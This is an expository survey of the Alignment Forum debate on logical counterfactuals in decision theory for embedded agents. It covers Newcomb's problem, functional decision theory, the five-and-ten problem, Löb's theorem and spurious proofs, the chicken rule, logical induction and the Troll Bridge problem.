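# How an agent should reason about actions it does not take: the Alignment Forum debate on logical counterfactuals, 2017 to 2020

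## Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among its options. In most versions, the agent works out what would follow if it took each option, then takes the one with the best prospects. Because the agent will take only one option, this method requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if something false were true. This causes little trouble for a person choosing a restaurant, because the person could have gone elsewhere and it is easy to describe a world much like this one in which that happened.

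The problem is harder for a deterministic computer program that can read its own code. Its code and input fix its output, so the claim that it returns anything else is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. Yet to choose well, the program must still compare what would follow from each of its options. Such a program is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it reasons about and so can know facts about its own workings. A logical counterfactual is a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible. Many philosophers call this a "counterpossible".

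From 2017 to 2020, researchers argued over what these counterfactuals mean and whether an agent can do without them. Many worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. Much of the argument took place on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek traces the motive to an earlier paper, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), and to the wish for a theory suited to artificial agents with access to their own source code.

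### Newcomb's problem

The debate took its first test case, Newcomb's problem, from academic philosophy, where Robert Nozick introduced it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as follows. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time and has already left, put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

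Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in box B, so its probability p that the box is full is the same for either choice. Taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she has almost certainly left box B empty, in which case the agent gets $1,000.

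Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, by conditioning its beliefs on having taken it. Given that it takes one box, box B is full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Given that it takes both, the figure is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box and usually leaves rich. (The paper at one point prints $999,000 for this agent's one-boxing, but its own table of payoffs gives $990,000.)

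When an agent can predict its own choices, though, conditioning is an unreliable guide to what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100 while certain that it will take the $1. Their version of EDT skips acts of probability zero, so the agent ignores the $100 and takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects that EDT need not work this way, since many authors allow conditional probabilities on events of probability zero. His objection appears in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his referee's report on their paper, which he later made public. In Yudkowsky and Soares's second example, the agent need not be certain of its choice. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray flips the choice, and the agent must then pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence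 that a ray has struck and that it will owe $1,000. It therefore takes the $1, which makes its belief true.

### Two calculators and a lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and so gets the million, but doesn't share evidential decision theory's tendency to treat every correlation as a reason to act. Their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would have the best results, counting the effects of that output everywhere the function is computed or predicted. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, their term for the relation between two physical systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, whether or not one causes the other.

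Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees the first display 7336 can be nearly sure that the second does too, though no signal passes between them. Two calculators on Earth might match because of some shared history, so they also imagine one built by aliens across the universe, and the displays still agree. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one. Levinstein and Soares (2020) similarly write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that several implementations of one function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

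Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator. She has a model of the agent's decision function, and to the extent that the model is accurate, her prediction must match the agent's act. An FDT agent who imagines taking both boxes therefore also imagines that the predictor foresaw this choice.

In the smoking lesion problem, which contrasts with Newcomb's, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Apart from the labels, an EDT agent faces the same payoff table as in Newcomb's problem, so it refrains because smoking would be bad news about its chance of cancer. A CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not compute or model the agent's decision function, so a different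 output from that function would not change whether the agent has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion problem is a poor example, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for an agent to learn about. The problem does show that FDT needs a way to distinguish predictor-like correlations from lesion-like ones.

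### The rule and its missing part

In its formal version FDT is a single line:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )

Here x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome, whose expectation E the agent wants to maximize. P is the agent's probability distribution over mathematical as well as physical facts. For example, it might include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

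The expression in quotation marks (the paper underlines the expression's arguments instead) names a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of the agent's own procedure. This self-reference is harmless because an agent can have a variable for a quantity without yet knowing its value. A CDT agent applies "do" to its physical act, while an FDT agent applies it to this variable, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting the variable to "one box" makes box B full with probability 0.99, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01 and the expected payoff to $11,000.

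A natural objection is that an FDT agent who has followed all this is now 99% sure that box B is full, so it might as well pick up the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent evaluates that thought by the same method. For it to take both boxes, its function would have to return something else, and in the world where the function returns something else the box is probably empty. (By the same reasoning an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when box B is transparent and visibly full, a verdict to which Chris Leong later objected.)

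All of this depends on the graph G, which Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to do without. They wanted an operator, "true", that takes any logical sentence and adjusts P to represent that sentence being true. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false (both were open when they wrote). With that operator, the agent could suppose that its function returns a and calculate the consequences. They could not define it because nobody had a theory of probabilities conditional on false logical sentences. So they treat G as an input, much as CDT does with a causal graph.

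Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect. Pearl explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for the wider structure that FDT requires. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It affects Newcomb's problem too, because how someone draws the graph determines whether the agent takes one box or two. Without an arrow from the decision function to the prediction, an agent using the same formula takes both boxes.

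### Can the agent avoid supposing the impossible?

Changing the agent's question from "what if my function returned something else?" to "what if I used a different function?" does not remove the impossible supposition, although the new question sounds like an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent goes through a list of functions, works out how well it would do with each, and imitates the best. But the agent's actual function, call it d, is the one that carries out this search, and d is what the predictor has modelled. To keep the prediction consistent with its act, the agent must still imagine the predictor treating d as if d behaved like some other function.

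Schwarz doubts that the supposition has to be impossible. He asks why the agent could not suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, which is contingent. Kocurek develops the idea by distinguishing two readings of "my decision function". If the phrase names one particular function, "my decision function returns something else" is mathematically false. If it is a description meaning "whichever function I use", the same sentence is contingent, because the agent uses other functions in other possible worlds. Kocurek argues that the descriptive reading is enough to support one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. It also suits people, who seldom know what function they run.

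The descriptive reading seems to work where the predictor studied the agent, because if the agent had run another program, she would have studied a different agent and predicted accordingly. It helps less with the alien calculator. If the machine in Paris had run another program, the one across the universe would still have run the old one, and the link that Yudkowsky and Soares care about would be gone. Kocurek also notes that the two readings are equivalent for an agent that is certain it would be running this very function whatever the function returned. Few people have that certainty, but a program that has read its own source code may well have it. On his argument, then, most people can choose without logical counterfactuals, but the embedded agents for whom FDT was designed still need them.

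### A technical difficulty or a philosophical one

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow class of questions, about how predictions of its action would change. They add that people already handle such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

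The first ground is the weakest, because a mathematician who wonders what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false does not know that it is true. Being unsure about a claim differs from supposing the opposite of what one knows, and progress on handling uncertainty has not settled how to do the other. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, made this point against his own side in 2019. By then, logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, had gone a long way towards handling the uncertainty. But Demski wrote that researchers had only been able to use it to build a kind of evidential conditional, which is closer to EDT than to what FDT needs.

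In his report, Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, because that is how the proof works. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square. Schwarz also questions whether the agent's beliefs would be coherent. An agent supposing that its function returns the wrong value presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic entails that the function does not return that value, so the agent's degrees of belief no longer respect logical entailment and are not strictly probabilities.

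Kocurek has a good answer to this second worry. He separates the "and" and "not" in the agent's own thinking from the "and" and "not" that the theorist uses to describe the agent. Under an impossible supposition, the agent may give probability 1 to a sentence that it would write as "A and not A". The theorist's description can still satisfy every law of probability, because in the theorist's language nothing both has and lacks a property. There are also several worked-out accounts of counterpossibles, including some that rank impossible worlds by similarity and some that add nodes for necessary truths to causal models, much as the graph G does.

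The answer does not supply a way to pick the right impossible scenario. Kocurek suggests that agents evaluate a counterpossible by trying out other interpretations of its words, and he grants that only a few of the countless interpretations are reasonable and that context decides which. He doubts that one similarity ordering or one graph will work in every case, and thinks that artificial agents might learn by trial which ones work. So the technical problem of whether one can suppose the impossible without incoherence looks soluble. That still leaves the question of what makes one such supposition correct and another mistaken, which does not seem merely technical.

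### Which function does a machine compute?

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued that there may be no correct answer for FDT to give. He takes the calculators from the FDT paper and adds a foreign model, identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The foreign calculator might compute the negative of each sum, or the sign might mean "positive" in its home country, in which case it computes exactly what the ordinary one does. MacAskill holds that the physical facts do not determine which description is correct. He argues that the same is true of a predictor's simulation of the agent, so whether an FDT agent should take one box would depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read symbols.

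Looser accounts of computation instead count too many systems as running the same function. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. MacAskill concludes that FDT is a "promissory note" without an account of its counterfactuals.

One commenter on the post replied that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that a fixed relabelling turns one into the other, and that FDT requires nothing more. If the simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent outputs "two-box", the agent can still see which pair of outputs it prefers. Weight, speed and power consumption differ too, but they don't affect the payoffs. This answers the objection about the minus sign. It is a weaker answer to the one about the economy, because a sufficiently contrived relabelling can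 match almost anything to anything, and the reply offers no rule for excluding such relabellings except relevance to the problem at hand.

Demski concedes more in his replies. He agrees that a successful account must not tie the economy to the agent's choice, and calls the indeterminacy a big challenge. To lessen the problem, he suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, like a Bayesian's starting probabilities, though he allows that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He also thinks we need facts about which computation is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. He would count the difficulty as damning if some rival theory could escape it, but at the time he thought none could. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a CDT agent's suppositions about physical events are ultimately suppositions about mathematics too.

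Another participant objected to this last argument, pointing out that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask, in a well-defined way, what would happen if its state were suddenly different. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Schwarz had already rejected a related charge made in the 2017 paper, that a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same. He replied that when one asks what would happen if the agent took one box, the scenario is one in which its function returns "one box". The comparison with CDT is therefore less favourable to FDT than its defenders hoped, at least for agents that do not know their own output in advance.

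Later exchanges have advanced the debate on this point only a little. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence posted in August 2025, derives one-boxing from the assumption that agent and predictor are subjunctively dependent, which is the point in dispute. A new attack on FDT in June 2026 led with the claim that logical counterfactuals can never be well defined. A reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, leaves that claim for others to address because its author says they don't know the research well enough.

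*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted on 3 July 2026, grants that FDT as stated relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms, and proposes to drop both. The agent first works out what a CDT agent would do. It then looks for relabellings that link its own decision process to some process in the world, using the methods engineers use to check that two programs do the same job, such as giving both a wide range of inputs and looking for one where they behave differently. For each link, it asks which policy would produce the best outcome if the linked process followed it too, and weights the answer by the probability that the link is real. If no alternative is better than the CDT act, the agent takes the CDT act.

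This scheme counts the foreign calculator as equivalent to the ordinary one. It excludes the economy, because nobody has found a link to it that an agent could test and use. It also excludes a predictor who merely checks for a gene correlated with two-boxing, since no trial would show the gene changing with the decision. The scheme improves on an unexplained graph because it specifies what evidence would justify drawing an arrow. But it eliminates less than it seems to, because the agent still assumes, for each policy in turn, that it adopts that policy, and a deterministic agent will adopt only one. A footnote to the post acknowledges that all but one of these analyses start from a false premise, and that reasoning far enough from such a premise leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. An agent that can prove theorems about its own code could reason that far.

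## The five-and-ten problem and the Embedded Agency sequence

In late 2018 Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who also worked at MIRI, published a series of illustrated posts about embedded agents. One of the posts, *Decision Theory* (2018), appeared on 31 October, and their *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a prose version of the series. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to results, so he compares his options by working out the result of each. Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, and she has no such function with which to evaluate the alternatives.

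The main example in "Embedded Agency" is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, wants as much money as possible, and knows everything about the situation, including its own code. Unlike Newcomb's problem, this one has no predictor or hidden boxes. The agent should obviously take the $10, but it is difficult to write down a way of reasoning that reliably leads it to do so.

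An agent that conditions its beliefs on its acts, as in EDT, needs the probability of each outcome B given each act A, which is P(B & A) / P(A). If the agent knows that it will not do A, then P(A) and P(B & A) are both 0, and the result is 0/0, which is undefined. A standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid knowing this, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so once it knows its own code, it also knows what that code returns. The accounts Schwarz mentioned allow conditioning on acts of probability zero, so they would give the agent a number for the bill it is not going to take, but that number would not necessarily be sensible.

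### Löb's theorem

Agents that reason by logical proof avoid the division by zero, but they have a worse problem. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers, PA can express claims about what a program returns and what PA itself proves. The notation □X means "X is provable in PA".

One might expect PA to prove □X → X for every X, since this only means that if X is provable, X is true. It does not. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X:

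□(□X → X) → □X

For example, let X be "2 + 2 = 5". PA can refute X, so "if X is provable, then X" amounts to "X is not provable". As LaVictoire explains in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), if PA proved that 2 + 2 = 5 is not provable, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it will never prove 2 + 2 = 5.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Suppose PA proves □X → X and, reasoning inside PA, assume that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is also provable, and so is "L is provable", because PA can check proofs. X is therefore provable, and X follows by □X → X. So PA proves "if L is provable, then X", which is equivalent to L, and therefore PA proves L. PA then also proves "L is provable", and hence X.

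### A valid proof that the $10 is worth nothing

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the universe is a program that returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, the utility is x, and if I take the 10, the utility is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The design looks cautious because the agent takes the 5 only if it has a proof that doing so is better.

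In PA, as in most formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, the utility is 5, and if it takes the 10, the utility is 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof in which the 5 does better, so it takes the 5.
3. The universe returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the 10. So P is true.
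4. These steps use only the code of the agent and the universe, so PA can carry them out itself. It thereby proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a "spurious proof", meaning a valid proof that an action has bad results which holds only because the agent will not take that action. PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 10. The two claims don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. Thinking for longer does not help, since the agent has made no logical mistake to discover.

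Several readers asked why the same reasoning could not show that the agent takes the 10. Under its code, the agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 is better, and takes the 10 only if it finds no such proof. PA cannot prove that the agent will find none, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything.

Another reader, Ian Televan, doubted that taking the $5 was a failure, since nobody had programmed this agent to maximize anything. Demski replied that the agent is supposed to do well, and that somebody unfamiliar with spurious proofs might write such an agent by accident. Demski added that something like it had once been a serious proposal.

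### Looking for short proofs first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 a default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what each bill yields, then take the bill with the higher proven yield. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the universe's code is simple enough to make the proofs that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10 very short.

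This success depends on the universe being easy to understand. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, imagined adding a long computation to the branch of the program that pays 10. The genuine proof then has to include that computation, but the spurious proof doesn't, because its claim about the 10 depends only on the agent not taking it. The spurious proof can therefore be much shorter.

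In Slepnev's main example, an agent acts on any valid proof it is given. A malicious search program looks only for a proof that the worse action is best. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent acts on it, which makes the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist. An agent can therefore be misled about its own options even if it checks that every argument is valid. Demski adds that this could easily happen by accident, because programmers who build theorem provers do not usually expect the search order to affect which theorems are true.

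### Uncertainty and exploration

An agent may know its source code perfectly, but it can't be certain that its hardware will run the code correctly, so it has reason to be unsure of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty seldom helps. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof about that 95%. Second, even if uncertainty gives every action a well-defined expected value, the value may be unreasonable. In their example, which resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray case, an agent always takes the left-hand path because it would go right only if a ray had damaged its circuits and left it insane.

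The commenter Gurkenglas proposed a version in which the agent takes the other bill with infinitesimal probability ε. If it found a proof that the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 0, it would expect 5 − 5ε but actually receive 5 + 5ε on average, so the proof would no longer make itself true. Garrabrant replied that this is exploration rather than uncertainty, because the agent does sometimes take the 10. To show that the proposal relied on a clean separation between agent and environment, he added a twin with the same code and the same choice, and a rule that both get nothing if they choose differently. If the agent can prove that its twin takes the 5, the 10 looks worthless again. Gurkenglas answered that the twin has its own chance of deviating, so the agent can prove only that the two almost certainly act alike. But this answer treats each agent's random bits as private and without effect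 on anything else, which an embedded agent cannot simply assume.

With ε-exploration, the agent takes each action with a small ordinary probability ε to learn what it leads to. Over many similar games, it learns that taking the $10 brings $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

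Exploration still teaches the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably, which matters whenever others respond to what kind of agent it is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

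### The chicken rule

The chicken rule is a stricter remedy for agents that use proofs. If an agent proves it will not take some action, it must take that action at once. Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in 2011, and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) made it the first step for an agent with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given sentence has a proof. If the oracle reports no such proof for any action, the agent finds a provable utility for each action and takes the one with the highest.

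Suppose PA proved P for this agent. P includes the claim that taking the $10 yields 0, and the universe's code shows that taking the $10 yields 10. From these together, PA would also prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, the universe would return 10, and P would be false. So a proof of P no longer makes P true, and the argument for □P → P fails at its second step. If everything PA proves is true, PA does not prove P. The agent finds only the ordinary proofs about the two bills and takes the $10.

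An agent that follows the chicken rule can never prove in advance what it will do. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, writes that it seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", and doubts whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. He nevertheless found that something like the rule is unavoidable for a simple class of agents. These agents know the order in which they consider possible payoffs for each action, and keep the first payoff they can prove. Benson-Tilsen proved that such an agent is guaranteed to choose well only if it starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove, vacuously, that the action had this payoff, and the agent would then favor that action. The search order therefore has the same effect as the chicken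 rule.

This helps explain Slepnev's later remark that some versions of the theory need no separate rule. Demski recommends one of these, proof-based decision theory, in which the agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. It solves the five-and-ten problem, but he warns that it fails on another problem, Troll Bridge.

### Agents that bet on mathematics

Most real agents cannot prove what will follow from their actions, so they rely on estimates. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, supplies such estimates for mathematical claims and improves them as reasoning goes on. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell bets on mathematical sentences, and the prices serve as probabilities. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

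In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that these agents can have the same kind of unfounded belief about actions they do not take. In his version of the five-and-ten problem, the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. Each day the agent compares the market's estimates of the two and takes the 5 only if the estimate for the 5 is higher. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition is not met. The trader pushes the estimate for the 5 to about 0.5 and the estimate for the 10 to about 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and the market cancels its bets about the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. In the limit the agent always takes the 5.

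Garrabrant proved only that some logical inductors behave this way. Sam Eisenstat, whom Demski credits with the Troll Bridge results, commented that this example can be fixed by requiring the market to follow ordinary logic and to give probability 1 to anything already proved. He thinks the example illustrates what can go wrong when an agent must generalize from experience because it can't prove what its actions lead to.

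Exploration also fixes the example, except on the small fraction of days when the agent tries the 5. But taking bad actions at random could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, and Garrabrant shows that exploration can also lead the agent to learn the wrong choice, in a case that is essentially Newcomb's problem with the agent's own beliefs as the predictor. Suppose, in rescaled units, that the agent receives the value of its bill plus 100 times the probability its own market assigned to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105. When the agent explores, however, the market's probability is already fixed, whichever bill it takes, so the 10 always looks better by 5 units. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and ends up with little more than 10.

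### Copies, predictors and secrets

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent in the five-and-ten problem must separate itself from the rest of the world so that it can treat the rest as a function of its action. In problems like Newcomb's, the world contains several things that resemble the agent, including copies of it and other agents' models of it. One might say that the agent fully controls an exact copy and has much less control over a rough model, but they know of no rule for how quickly control should fall as the resemblance weakens.

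A predictor may also tell the agent its prediction. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, an accurate predictor cannot announce its prediction. If the agent sometimes does what it hears, the predictor can steer it by choosing which prediction to announce. The agent can protect itself by choosing how it would respond to every possible announcement in a way that benefits it. To do this, it has to consider what it would do after observations it never makes.

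Garrabrant devised a card game that shows why this matters even if nobody announces a prediction. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice but cannot see her, then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's losses give him a reason to report p honestly.

Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she is dealt a high card. Her expected loss before the deal is then 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. So she does better on average by always hiding her card, even though showing a low one would save her 25 cents at that moment.

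Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends hiding it. Under UDT, an agent does what its earlier self would have committed to before making any observations. The earlier self compares whole policies by their average results over all the situations that might arise.

This requires an earlier self that could foresee all of those situations. For a Bayesian agent, that earlier self is its prior, the probabilities it starts with, which must cover every possibility. But an embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. When a reader asked whether an agent could commit to UDT now and work out the details when a decision arrives, Demski replied that it would still need a particular prior to do that. Garrabrant had found the same obstacle in logical induction. A logical inductor has no prior that the agent could return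 to, so the agent has no obvious way to choose as if it had not yet done some calculation.

### Are there correct counterfactuals?

The five-and-ten problem looks easy from the outside, where it is obvious that taking the $10 would bring $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because whoever sets up a decision problem describes the world first and then inserts an agent, and can try another agent if the first does badly. That description already has a hole where the agent goes, and most of the difficulty lies in making the hole. An agent inside the world cannot observe where the hole is.

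Demski and Garrabrant therefore ask whether "correct" counterfactuals exist, or whether people are fooling themselves with how they state the problem. They leave this open, but they don't think calling counterfactuals subjective would remove the mystery, since intelligent agents plainly do something when they decide. A person who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent in the five-and-ten problem makes an equally absurd prediction about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because the confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about the world, not because they expect future machines to have trouble choosing between two banknotes.

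The most probing objection came from a commenter called Shmi, who asked why an agent that knows its own action should think about any other. Shmi argued that the agent could examine its algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop there, since anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov asked in reply what the agent should do if the examination shows that it takes the $5, since it doesn't have to act on that result. A programmer can easily write an agent that takes the $10 whenever it concludes that it will take the $5, and an accurate examination of such an agent will never reach that conclusion. So an agent needs sensible responses even to conclusions about itself that it will never reach. Shmi answered that the agent just needs a better tool for analysing algorithms. But a perfect tool would show that Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5, and stopping there would leave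 it with the $5, so Shmi's proposal works only for an agent already designed to choose well.

Televan had a better description of what people do. He wrote that when he imagined choosing the worse option, he was "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never choose it. Demski agreed and said the problem is to formalize this blindness so that an agent reliably gets good results. Chris Leong had already proposed such an approach, in which the agent deliberately forgets some of what it knows.

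## The Troll Bridge problem and the replies to it

An agent that looks for short proofs first usually takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, which suggests that proof length might help to separate real consequences from spurious ones. Garrabrant turned this idea into the conjecture that B is what would really follow if A were true, provided that PA has a short proof that A implies B and every proof that A implies not-B is much longer. He deliberately left "really" undefined, because defining it would solve many open problems about logical counterfactuals.

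Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case in which the conjecture gives the wrong answer. An agent chooses between action 1, which gives it 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2, which gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 gives 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. But hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent would get 10 if it took action 1.

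To show this, Eisenstat adds an assumption to PA: the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0.

1. Since the agent does not get 0, PA is consistent.
2. Since the agent takes action 1, PA must prove that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
4. A consistent PA cannot refute something it proves, so adding the assumption to PA causes no contradiction.

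The enlarged theory has now proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. PA therefore refutes the assumption, which means it proves that action 1 pays 0. It has no proof that action 1 pays anything else, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 and that PA would have been inconsistent. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length, PA does prove that action 1 pays 10, through a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than the agent's limit, and the proof that action 1 pays 0 is short.

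Eisenstat traces the problem to step 2, which reasons from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. The reasoning is logically valid but "causally backwards". Pearl's "do" operator avoids such reasoning by cutting the arrows that lead into the variable it sets, but Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logic. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes an attempt to save the conjecture by measuring proof length differently, but a counterexample of Eisenstat's refutes that version too.

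### The troll and the proof

Demski retold the problem in *Troll Bridge* in August 2019. He credited the results to Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Tsvi. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent gets +10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying off the bridge, and −10 for being blown up. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent.

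The agent uses proof-based decision theory, so it chooses the action for which it can prove the highest utility. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses.
2. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves some better result for crossing than −10.
3. PA has then proved two different results for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
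4. It follows vacuously that if the agent crosses, the utility is +10, so PA proves this as well. But such a proof makes the agent cross. PA can check this from the agent's code, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.

So if PA proves P, crossing does lead to −10, and so P is true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and does not cross.

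The post omits steps 3 and 4, which a commenter worked out. Another commenter, Stuart, found a more serious gap: the post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. In general, one cannot go from "A implies that □B → B" to "A implies B". If A is the sentence □B → B, the first claim is trivial, but PA usually cannot prove the second. The version above avoids the problem because P is the whole conditional. It discharges the assumption that the agent crosses by the end of step 5, then applies the theorem to □P → P with no assumption in force.

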